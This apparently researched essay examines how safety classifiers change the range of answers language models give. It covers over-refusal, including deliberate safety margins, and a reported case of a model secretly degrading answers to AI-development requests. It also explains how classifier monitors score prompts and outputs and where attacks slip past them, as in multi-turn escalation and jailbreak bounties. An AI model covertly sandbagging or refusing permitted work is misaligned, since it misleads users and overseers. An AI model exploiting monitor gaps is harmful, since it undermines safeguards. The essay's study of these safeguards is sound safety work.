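# Do safety classifiers narrow what a language model will say when users press it?

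## What safety classifiers are and what it means to narrow a model's answers

A safety classifier is a program that runs alongside a language model and checks the conversation for prohibited content, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. It scores the user's message, the model's answer or both. If the score passes a threshold, the system withholds the answer or sends the request to another model. Some classifiers use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, instead of its text. Anthropic runs classifiers on its current Claude models and has described them at length, so much of the public evidence comes from the company that built the system.

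A model can also refuse without a classifier, because its developer trained it to. Anyone who asks whether classifiers narrow what a model will say has to distinguish refusals caused by a classifier from those caused by training, and define what counts as narrower.

### One answer out of many

A language model builds an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a user asks the same question twice, the wording will probably differ, and occasionally the substance will too. A system's *response space* is the set of answers it could give to a request, with the probability of each, and *narrowing* is a reduction in that space.

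Refusals are subject to the same randomness. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices). Another model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests drew more than one label over the 20 runs. One request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Responses to requests about self-harm hardly varied.

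Some of those flips are noise from the labelling model, and the four models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for those. But the effect also appears in ordinary use. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) searched logs of real conversations with 15 deployed models and found near-identical prompts, some exact duplicates, that the same model had refused in one conversation and answered in another. A single refusal is only one sample of a model's possible responses, so it doesn't show that the answer is no longer in the response space.

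### Two ways to withhold an answer

A *model refusal* is a refusal that the model itself writes because of its training. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two generations of that training. Earlier ChatGPT models learned to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the intent that the prompt suggested. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a method that rewards safe output instead. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a polite refusal that gives a short reason and points to alternatives.

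A *classifier block* occurs when the classifier prevents or stops an answer, regardless of what the model would have written. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the Claude Fable 5 model that the company released in June, treats training and classifiers as separate defences, neither of them perfect alone. A model that refuses a request may answer it on another attempt, because the refusal was one of several responses it might have written. A block comes from a different program applying its own threshold, and Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, says that resending a declined request to the same model usually leads to another refusal.

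The two are easy to confuse from the outside. According to Anthropic's billing guide, the company's API returns the same stop reason for both, and a developer has to check a second field to learn which classifier fired.

Refusals also differ in how much they give the user. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to different refusals, sorts responses into direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. Direct and explained refusals are *hard refusals* if they give no part of what the user asked for. Redirection and deliberately vague partial answers are forms of *deflection*, which avoids the request by changing the subject, generalising or offering something safer. A classifier doesn't write text, so if it blocks a response and nothing else replaces it, the result is a hard refusal.

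Models often deflect harmful requests. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. In 77% of cases the model wrote a message that did not comply, and 55% of those messages offered to help with something else, while 39% supplied a safer substitute (a message could do both). Safety filters blocked another 2% of requests before any message came back, which Li and colleagues call in some ways "a maximally bare refusal". That 2% is an average over six model families reached through an outside service, so it is a poor guide to how often any one company's classifiers fire.

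### A student asks about a toxin

A biology student might ask how a certain toxin affects cells. This is a textbook question, but it also falls under toxicology, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists as a dual-use field, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or a weapon. Under the rules in that post, Fable 5 answers educational questions about biology itself but passes dual-use requests to a less capable model. The student's question could be classed as either educational or dual-use.

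A classifier reads the prompt before the model starts writing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, but it also starts with the prompt alone. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks in its consumer products also cover files, memory and search results. A student who attaches a toxicology paper could therefore have a question blocked that would have passed without the attachment.

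If the prompt passes the classifier, the model generates an answer. Its training affects whether the student gets a full account of what the toxin does inside the cell, a general account without specifics, or a refusal.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, built at Anthropic, in which an output classifier produces a new score at every token and can stop the answer at that point. The system's written rules restrict purifying dangerous chemicals and scaling up production, but permit school-level chemistry. If an answer began with cell biology and moved on to purifying a dangerous chemical, the classifier might stop it partway through.

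After a block, the system may use a *fallback*, which sends the request to a different, usually less capable model. For example, if the system blocks a student's dual-use toxicology question to Claude Opus 5.5, the question goes to Opus 5, and the student sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Opus 5 has its own training and safeguards, so it has its own range of possible answers and may still refuse. If automatic switching is off, the conversation pauses instead, and the student can edit the message and try again.

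Whether Fable 5 answers a question also depends on when it is asked. Anthropic launched the model in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August it retrained the biology classifier, and in its own tests biology queries fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often. The student's question would very likely have gone to the weaker model in June. By late August, the same Fable 5 was much more likely to answer it.

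*Over-refusal* means refusing or blocking a harmless request, as when the student asks a harmless question and gets no answer. Researchers test for it with prompts that look toxic but aren't, as *Robust Critics* (2026) does. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include a model declining factual questions it could have answered correctly, which has to do with uncertainty rather than safety.

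Some over-refusal is deliberate. To let fewer harmful requests through, Anthropic sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that it knows are probably benign, and calls this band a safety margin. The *flag rate*, the share of all queries on which a classifier intervenes, can be tiny across a company's whole traffic even when the classifier is a nuisance in one subject. Sharma and colleagues found the increase in false alarms more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

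### Who is pressing, and how

Suppose the student rephrases the request. This is mild pressure from someone with nothing to hide. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, reports that many felt a refusal had miscast them as a risk and wanted a chance to explain what they had meant. Giving users that chance would carry little risk if they were all like this. But Anthropic points out that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and their reworded requests may look much the same to a classifier as the student's.

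Many users don't press after a refusal. Kireyev compared what people did after a refusal with what they did after an answer to a nearly identical prompt. The data allowed a precise estimate for 13 combinations of model and conversation log. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In one, with GPT-3.5-turbo, the estimate was an increase of 8 points, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying what the model had refused, but the margin of error includes zero, so the evidence for an increase is weak. The measure also counts any further message, even if the user had changed the subject.

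Other users keep arguing. They object, reframe the request, and build on whatever the model conceded earlier, none of which takes technical skill. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that had first refused harmful requests became more likely to comply as a simulated user persisted, and safety began to decline around the third or fourth level of the conversation. This is probably because earlier concessions stay in the text from which the model continues. The finding doesn't show how a separate classifier would handle the same conversation.

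Skilled attackers look for weaknesses in the system itself, and developers pay such people to find them first, a practice known as *red teaming*. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 participants through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes of this kind. They told participants how the system was built, gave them ten prohibited questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that defeats the safeguards on most prohibited questions in a domain. Anthropic grades other jailbreaks as less serious. A minor jailbreak gets into the safety margin or sometimes into ambiguous territory, and a narrow harmful one unlocks only a specific dangerous behaviour.

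The groups partly overlap, since some of the paid red teamers also escalated slowly over many turns, but each group needs separate evidence. A system might resist people with $15,000 at stake and also refuse the student, who tries twice and gives up. Or it might answer the student's second wording and eventually comply with someone who argues all afternoon.

### What "narrower" can mean

Narrowing can mean that fewer kinds of answer reach the user. In that sense, a classifier block counts as narrowing because the student doesn't get the explanation they would otherwise have received, unless a fallback model supplies something like it.

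A filter placed beside a model can block an answer, but it doesn't make the model itself more restricted, because the model's own probabilities stay the same. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day in June 2026. It says that they share one underlying model and that Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners. Most of the difference between what the two will deliver presumably lies outside the shared model. OpenAI's safe-completion training, by contrast, changes what the model itself tends to write, even if no classifier ever fires.

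A model's answers can also be narrowed by how much they contain. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues compared each answer with those of a model trained without safety limits. They counted an attack as successful on a question if the answer earned at least half the score of a typical unrestricted one. A reply can be on topic, polite and apparently complete, and still score below that threshold. For a time, Fable 5 weakened some of its answers on purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that the model's system card, the safety document published with it, disclosed that Fable 5 would do this for requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. After protests from researchers and developers, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that such requests would visibly fall back to another model.

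The same system can count as narrowed under one of these readings and not under another. If a developer trains a model to give a safe overview where it used to refuse flatly, users gain a new kind of answer but still don't get the detail. If a blocked request falls back to a weaker model, users may get much the same kinds of answer with less content. The weaker model may handle the student's question just as well but may not be good enough for a working toxicologist. Counting refusals does little to show how far answers have narrowed in either case.

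Whether a classifier narrows a model's answers also depends on what the guarded model is compared with. Anthropic argues that its very broad biology classifier widened access overall, because the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while the safeguards improved. The student in June got less than an unguarded Fable 5 would have given, but without Fable 5 the student would have had no more help with biology and a weaker model for everything else. The argument is fair, but Anthropic is defending its own choice, and outsiders can't check how long the delay would have been.

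## How blocking changes the distribution of answers

How much a classifier narrows the answers to a question depends on how often it blocks the model's answer and on what the system delivers instead. For a single prompt, let *p* be the model's distribution over answers, so that p(y) is the probability that the model writes answer *y*. Let *B* be the set of answers the classifier blocks, and *b* their total probability. If *b* is 0.5, the classifier blocks the model's answer half the time.

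*Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) describes a filtered model in much the same way. *B* contains everything that scores at or above the classifier's threshold, harmful or not, so a lower threshold makes *B* larger.

*Total variation distance* is one measure of the difference between the distributions of answers with and without blocking. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) defines it as half the sum, over all answers, of the absolute difference between each answer's probabilities in the two distributions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. It equals the largest change in the probability of any set of answers.

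*Entropy*, H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures the variety within one distribution in bits. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with four equally likely answers has an entropy of 2 bits.

### What replaces a blocked answer

The simplest system shows the same notice every time it blocks an answer. Allowed answers keep their probabilities, blocked answers drop to zero, and the notice gets the blocked answers' total probability, *b*. The absolute changes sum to 2*b*, so the total variation distance, which is half that sum, is *b*.

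Each blocked answer *y* has probability *b* × *r*(*y*), where *b* is the total probability of the blocked answers and *r*(*y*) is the answer's share of that total. Together, the blocked answers contribute −*b* log₂ *b* + *b* × H(blocked) to the entropy, where H(blocked) is the entropy of those shares. A single notice that replaces them has probability *b* and contributes only −*b* log₂ *b*. Blocking therefore lowers entropy by *b* × H(blocked), the variety among the blocked answers weighted by how often they would have come up.

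A system can also sample again until an answer passes. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) did this to protect its study participants, using OpenAI's moderation classifier to check each response. Under this rule, the chance of ending on an allowed answer *y* is p(y) + b p(y) + b² p(y) + … = p(y)/(1 − b), so the probability of every allowed answer grows by the same factor. The total variation distance is again *b*, because the blocked answers' total probability, *b*, moves to the allowed ones.

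Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, show that resampling gives the original distribution conditional on passing the filter. Of all the distributions that avoid the blocked answers, this one is closest to the original by Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how two distributions differ. Deleting forbidden words as the model writes doesn't have this property. Suppose a model starts half its answers with one opening and half with another. The first opening leads to a forbidden word nine times in ten, and the second never does. With resampling, only one delivered answer in 11 has the first opening. If the system instead removes the forbidden word as it comes up, half of the answers still have that opening, because the model has already written it by then.

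Resampling takes many tries when most answers are blocked. The average is 1/(1 − *b*), which is 2 when *b* is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *b* is 1, the system never finishes, so a real one needs a limit. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) sets such a limit for a scheme that draws candidates from several models and abstains if it accepts none after *R* rounds. With a single model and a classifier, the same limit would give the user a notice with probability *b*^*R*. Otherwise, the user would get an allowed answer, drawn according to the rescaled probabilities.

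If the system falls back on a second model with distribution *f*, that model supplies the answer with probability *b*. An allowed answer then has probability p(y) + b f(y), and any other answer has probability b f(y). Answers that the first model never gives can now appear. The total variation distance is *b* if the second model never produces a blocked answer, and smaller if it does, because it restores some of the probability the classifier removed. Entropy can rise or fall. If the second model's answers don't overlap with the allowed ones, entropy changes by b × (H(f) − H(blocked)), so it rises if the second model's answers are more varied than the ones they replace.

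### A worked example

Suppose the biology student's question about a toxin has five possible answers, and the classifier blocks the two most likely. The fallback model in the last column gives one of two new answers with equal probability.

| | No classifier | Fixed notice | Resampling | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 (blocked) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 2 (blocked) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
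| Answer 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Answer 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Answer 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Notice | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| New answer 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| New answer 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.26 | 1.76 | 1.52 | 2.26 |
| Distance from no classifier | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two blocked answers are equally likely, so the entropy within *B* is 1 bit. Since *b* is 0.5, replacing them with a notice lowers the total entropy by half a bit. Resampling gives a lower entropy than the notice only because the notice counts as an answer. Counting it makes a system that refuses half the time look more varied than one that always replies. The fallback leaves the entropy unchanged, even though half of all requests now get an answer the first model wouldn't have given.

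Entropy in bits is easier to picture as an effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. This number is two raised to the power of the entropy. In the example, it is 4.8 with no classifier, 3.4 with a notice and 2.9 with resampling.

### When losing an answer raises entropy

Removing an answer can raise entropy. Suppose the model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and four others with probability 0.05 each. The entropy is 1.12 bits. If the classifier blocks the common answer and the system resamples, the other four become equally likely and the entropy rises to 2 bits. By this measure the responses are more varied, even though users can no longer get the most common answer.

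Blocking raises entropy when the blocked answers are common and much alike. If b is the probability that an answer is blocked, the entropy before blocking is h(b) + b × H(blocked) + (1 − b) × H(allowed), where h(b) is the entropy of the outcome "blocked or allowed". After resampling, it is H(allowed). Entropy rises whenever H(allowed) exceeds H(blocked) by more than h(b)/b. In this example, entropy rises because the difference is 2 bits and h(b)/b is 0.90 bits.

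A fixed notice would leave the entropy at 1.12 bits, because it replaces one answer with another of the same probability, 0.8. The total variation distance does reflect the loss, and is 0.8 for both the notice and resampling. Entropy is useful for comparing how varied two systems are, but it can't show whether the answer a user wanted is still available. Supporting a claim that a classifier has narrowed the delivered answers therefore requires at least *b* as well.

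### Blocking the prompt instead of the answer

An input classifier runs before the model answers, so its decision doesn't depend on what the model would have written, and *b* is either 0 or 1 for any given prompt. If *b* is 0, the distribution doesn't change. If *b* is 1, a notice leaves a single outcome with an entropy of 0 bits, resampling can't help, and a fallback replaces the distribution with the second model's. The block also removes harmless answers, including the model's own refusals and deflections.

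Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, measured how much difference this makes. The team, from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, collected responses from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 to 1,250 hand-written prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, many of them deliberately harmful. They applied Microsoft's production filter to the prompt, the response, or both. People labelled each response for harm and relevance. The researchers called an outcome useful if the user saw a harmless, relevant response. A refusal could qualify if it engaged with the request.

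| What the filter checked | Useful outcomes | Harmful responses shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.0% | 3.68% |
| The response | 85.7% | 2.40% |
| The prompt | 47.8% | 1.28% |
| Both | 45.8% | 0.96% |

Checking the prompt eliminated nearly half of the useful outcomes. Hu and colleagues think this is because a modern model already declines or safely handles most harmful requests, so a filter on the response has only a few bad answers to catch. The prompt filter blocked those safe responses along with the harmful ones. But it let fewer harmful responses through than the response filter, and a developer who can't tolerate 2.4% may accept that loss.

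The size of the gap depends a lot on the harmful prompts. In the same comparison on ToxicChat, a public set of real user prompts, a different filter gave useful outcomes 92.6% of the time when it checked the response and 84.3% when it checked the prompt. Each experiment used the same filter in every position, and filters designed separately for prompts and responses might do better.

For an exact prompt, *b* is 0 or 1, but a small change in wording can switch it from one to the other. Averaged over all the ways the student might phrase the toxin question, the chance of a block can therefore be anywhere between 0 and 1. Some systems, however, give different results for an identical prompt. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes a tool for altering images in social media feeds. The tool's developers found that Google's Gemini sometimes refused to produce lawful medical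 imagery and then produced it from the same input, and that trying again usually worked. A fixed rule applied to the prompt alone would give the same result each time. The variation could come from a check on the output or from the model itself sometimes refusing, and the developers couldn't tell which.

### Rare blocks over many queries

Even when a classifier rarely blocks a single query, the chance of at least one block grows with the number of queries. Suppose a classifier blocks 0.05% of queries. If blocks are independent, somebody who sends 40 queries has about a 2% chance (1 − 0.9995⁴⁰) of being blocked at least once. Over 1,000 queries, the chance is 39%.

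Blocks aren't independent, because one person's queries tend to be about the same topics. A toxicologist, for example, asks about toxins all week. A blocked user may also send the same question again, and a classifier that reads the whole conversation uses the earlier text as input to every later decision. Usage is also uneven. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) found in *NoveltyBench* that a small number of internet addresses accounted for a disproportionate share of a log of a million ChatGPT conversations, enough to skew the topics towards anime.

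Clustering concentrates the blocks on fewer users. Suppose that one user in 100 works in a field where the classifier blocks 5% of queries, and that nobody else is ever blocked. The average block rate across all users is still 0.05%. After 40 queries, people in that field have met two blocks on average, and 87% of them have met at least one. Those who have met a block make up less than 1% of all users, compared with the 2% expected if blocks fell independently across everyone's queries.

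### Counting answers that differ in meaning

The calculations so far treat every distinct text as a separate answer. By that standard, a model that phrases one fact in 50 ways is highly varied, and replacing an answer with a paraphrase counts as much as replacing it with a refusal. The calculations also don't measure quality, usefulness or tone, so a curt notice and a considerate one produce the same figures.

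The effect of blocking on usefulness is easy to calculate if answers can be scored for it. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines one of a guardrail's drawbacks as the expected drop in usefulness from the original output to the guarded one. In all three cases above, this drop is *b* times the average usefulness of the blocked answers minus that of their replacements. If blocked answers would have scored 8 out of 10 and *b* is 0.5, the drop is 4 points with a notice that scores 0 and 1 point with a fallback that scores 6.

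Variety in meaning is harder to measure. Counting different word pairs takes little computation, but the count also rises when answers say the same thing in different words. Some researchers instead turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses the Vendi score, which computes an effective number of distinct answers from the similarities between all pairs. As an alternative, the paper has a language model judge which answers are similar, groups them into clusters and computes the entropy over the clusters. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the pair counts as similar only if it is judged similar both times. Clusters are built by linking similar pairs, so two quite different answers can land in one cluster if enough intermediate answers connect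 them.

Zhang and colleagues used a more practical test, which treats two answers as different if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79 of the remaining 100. They then counted the different answers in ten samples from each of 20 models. GPT-4o averaged 2.9, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8 and the very small Llama 3.2-1B 6.7. These are old models, and the small one's variety had little value. On a second score, which gives no credit for repeats, weights each answer by quality and gives later answers less weight, Llama 3.2-1B got 2.8 out of 10, below GPT-4o's 3.3. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) addresses the same problem by counting only answers that are both valid and different in meaning.

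Ten identical block notices from a classifier count as one distinct answer, and so do ten copies of an excellent reply. A score must also measure quality to distinguish the two cases.

Automatic measures of diversity also need to be checked against human judgment. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), three annotators sorted batches of answers into as many groups as they chose, without knowing how each batch was produced. The paper's measure, CDiv, matched their judgments of which batches were less varied than purely human work and which were more varied. The tasks were creative, so this agreement may not hold for technical questions.

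*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) points out that taking equally many samples from two models can understate the difference in how varied their answers are. A few samples may reveal everything a repetitive model will say while missing most of a varied model's rarer claims. The remedy is to estimate how much of each model's range its samples cover, then cut each set of samples down to the lowest level of coverage. The same problem would arise when comparing a system with and without a classifier.

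No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have sampled the same sensitive prompts many times with a safety classifier on and off and measured the variety of the answers. *NoveltyBench* doesn't provide this comparison, because Zhang and colleagues first used a safety classifier to remove inappropriate prompts from the ChatGPT log. Hu and colleagues came closest by comparing outcomes with and without a filter, but they measured usefulness and harm, not variety.

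Their work gives some idea of how replacement answers differ from the originals. In one version of the system, a second model rewrote each blocked response and the filter checked the result. This raised the share of useful outcomes from 85.7% to 95.0%, and the same 30 harmful responses reached users as before. But the rewrites contained less than the originals. In a review of 109 examples, 37 rewrites kept the substance of the answer but averaged 248 words, down from 382. The other 72 were refusals tailored to the request. They averaged 61 words, down from 326, and often repeated the same stock phrases. Some rewrites on subjects close to self-harm left out information about crisis support. The researchers chose the examples to study how rewriting works, so the figures don't show how often users would lose that much content.

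## How the classifiers decide

Which answers a system blocks depends on how its classifier computes a score and where the developer sets the threshold. Many classifiers first compute a raw score, or *logit*, which can be any number and increases with the material's resemblance to prohibited content. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a logit *z* into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −4 becomes 0.02.

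Anthropic has published two classifier designs in enough detail to follow each step, one by Sharma and colleagues in January 2025 and one by Cunningham and colleagues in January 2026.

### Rules for what is prohibited and what is permitted

Sharma and colleagues began with a *constitution*, a set of rules in plain language. Their published example, on chemical weapons, prohibits help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and with evading export controls or suppliers' checks. It has no rule about what such a chemical does inside a cell, so the biology student's question about a toxin would fall outside it. Anthropic's later rules for Fable 5 are much broader.

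Another list covers what the classifier should let through, including everyday chemistry, such as how soap and batteries work, and even very basic or vague information about chemical weapons. It also covers harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as phishing, because this classifier only has to recognise chemical weapons. Some entries, such as scaling up agricultural production and purifying natural gas, share words with the prohibited list. These examples presumably teach the classifier that such words alone don't make a request dangerous.

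Writing down what is permitted also helps to catch attacks. Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without examples from the permitted list, and found that the examples improved robustness by more than 40%, even though both versions also trained on a general pool of harmless conversations. This is probably because, if harmless chemistry gets high scores, the developer has to raise the blocking threshold to let it through, and more attacks then score below the threshold.

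The researchers use the constitution mainly to guide how they create training examples. A model without safety training writes requests for every category on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each request. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers produce more examples by translating and rephrasing the existing ones and applying known styles of attack. The classifier learns to separate harmful from harmless text using these invented examples, so it will probably misapply any rule they misrepresent.

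The classifiers worked best when Anthropic fine-tuned a model that had only learned to predict text. Starting from a model with safety training gave worse results, probably because the model had already learned a different idea of harm. For example, it might treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous, even when the rules cover only chemical weapons.

### Scoring the prompt

The input classifier is a language model. The system places the user's conversation in a template that describes what to look for and ends with an unfinished sentence about whether the conversation was harmful. The classifier predicts the next word, and the score comes from that word's probability.

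Besides chemical weapons content, the template has the classifier flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, and any dialogue too garbled to understand. Anthropic added this rule because the output classifier reads the answer without the prompt and might not recognise an encoded harmful answer. The rule also blocks some harmless requests. For example, a novelist who wants to teach the model an invented language could trigger it.

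### Scoring the answer at every token

At each token *t* of the answer, the output classifier computes a logit zₜ and converts it to a probability sₜ = σ(zₜ). This is the estimated probability, given the text so far, that the complete answer will be harmful.

In training, each complete answer has a label *u*, which is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Sharma and colleagues minimise this loss:

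L = λ × L(next token) + Σₜ BCE(u, sₜ)

BCE (binary cross-entropy) penalises confident mistakes. The penalty is −log sₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − sₜ) for a harmless one, so an estimate of sₜ = 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 if the answer is harmful and 2.30 if it is harmless. The first term of the loss, weighted by λ, penalises poor predictions of the next token and discourages the classifier from fitting its examples too closely.

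The system stops the answer at the first token whose score passes the threshold. Later tokens can't undo that decision, so the researchers also train the classifier on the *cumulative maximum*, the highest score so far:

cₜ = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ)

If the scores at four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the cumulative maximum is 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. Training on the cumulative maximum alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects the update. The researchers therefore start with the token's own score, sₜ, and shift gradually to the cumulative maximum, cₜ, finishing three-quarters of the way through training.

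Because the system stops an answer at the first high score, it blocks every answer that begins with an opening above the threshold. An answer might open with an alarming description of a chemical and then explain how to avoid exposure, but the user would never see the explanation if the opening crossed the threshold. Longer answers also have more chances to cross it.

An answer can also reveal too much before its score is high enough for the classifier to block it. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 complete responses to automated attacks. If the output classifier had blocked a response, they cut it off at the point where its score crossed the threshold. A language model judged 117 of these shortened answers harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

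The template method used for prompts was also more accurate on answers, but the researchers scored answers token by token because that makes it simpler to show an answer as the model writes it.

### Setting the threshold on ordinary conversations

The 2025 system has one threshold for prompts and another for answers, and crossing either triggers a block. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on false alarms. Two limits used WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations, and the whole system could refuse at most 5% of single-turn ones. The third limit allowed an increase of up to 5 points on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal.

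Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler rule in most of their experiments. They set the threshold so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Some of those conversations may deserve a block, so the false-alarm rate may be lower than 0.1%.

This rule fixes the share of ordinary conversations that the classifier blocks, but those conversations can still be concentrated in one subject, such as chemistry. A better classifier therefore blocks the same share of ordinary conversations and catches more attacks, unless the developer lowers the 0.1%.

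A system's flag rate on WildChat doesn't exactly match its rate on live traffic. Two of the systems set to flag 0.1% of WildChat flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. They guarded different Claude models, whose users may have asked about different things.

Classifiers with the same basic design can block very different shares of traffic. Sharma and colleagues prioritized robustness in a prototype they built for red teaming, which refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. They then expanded the list of permitted topics, recalibrated the thresholds and added more variety to the training data. The resulting system covered the same weapons and refused about 1.74% of traffic.

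### Reading the answer together with the prompt

An answer such as "yes, for about two hours" could be about boiling beans or making a nerve agent, and a classifier that reads only the answer can't tell which. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this, and replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. As the model writes, this classifier scores each batch of tokens together with the prompt. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier also worked well on a prompt followed by part of an answer.

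An output-only classifier with a fixed threshold treats the same answer the same way, whatever the question was. An exchange classifier also considers the prompt, so the same answer can pass after one question and lead to a block after another. In principle, context can make an answer look better as well as worse. For instance, a list of toxic doses might score as less harmful after a question from a poison-control nurse. But an alarming question can still lead to a block by itself, because the classifier scores the prompt first.

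The change roughly halved the rate at which red teamers found serious weaknesses per query. It also increased the compute needed for classification by 50%, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

### A cheap check before a costly one

To reduce the compute required, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small classifier, which uses about a third as much compute as the main one, scores every exchange and passes roughly 10% of them to the main classifier. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units on average. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that total. With newer models and more efficient software as well, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier.

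A cascade also changes which answers get blocked. The 2025 system blocks anything that either its input or output classifier flags, while this cascade blocks only what both the small classifier and the main classifier flag. The small classifier can therefore raise many false alarms without annoying users, because the main classifier clears most of them.

The strong classifier in a cascade cannot catch a harmful exchange that the small classifier misses. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys how companies screen traffic, points out that the strong classifier receives only what the small one flags. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

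### Reading the model's activations

Their final system replaces the small classifier with an activation probe. A language model computes activations for every token anyway, so the probe only has to multiply them by a set of learned weights and add the results:

sₜ = σ(W · aₜ + c)

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token *t* from every layer of the model, W is the list of weights, and c is a constant. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

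A single token can produce a high score by chance. In training, the researchers therefore average the probe's logits over the latest 16 tokens:

mₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens in a 16-token window have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8, the average is −1.4, which gives a probability of 0.20. The one token alone would have a probability above 0.99. It would take four such tokens among the 16 to bring the average above 0. Smoothing therefore keeps isolated spikes from triggering a response, but it may also let a harmful passage run a few tokens longer before triggering one. In tests, windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through.

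In deployment, the system instead uses an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the previous average. The system then has to store only one number between tokens, rather than the 16 latest logits that a 16-token window would require.

The loss deals with another problem. Two exchanges can share a harmless opening, after which only one turns harmful. Since each label applies to a whole exchange, an ordinary loss pushes the probe's estimate for the opening towards 0.5. The researchers avoid this by giving more weight to positions where the probe's score is high:

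L = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(u, σ(mₜ)), where wₜ = exp(mₜ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(mᵢ/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all positions in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The setting τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. With a very large τ, all positions count equally. Cunningham and colleagues use τ = 1.

For example, suppose an exchange has only two scored positions, an opening with an averaged logit of −4 and a later passage with 2. Their weights are 0.0025 and 0.9975. If the exchange is harmful, the opening adds only 0.01 to the loss, compared with 4.02 if it had a weight of 1, so the probe can score an innocent opening as innocent. If the exchange is harmless, the later passage is a false alarm and adds 2.12. This large penalty suits a system in which one high score can cut off the rest of an answer. For probes, this loss worked better than training on the cumulative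 maximum, as in the 2025 system.

### Combining the two scores

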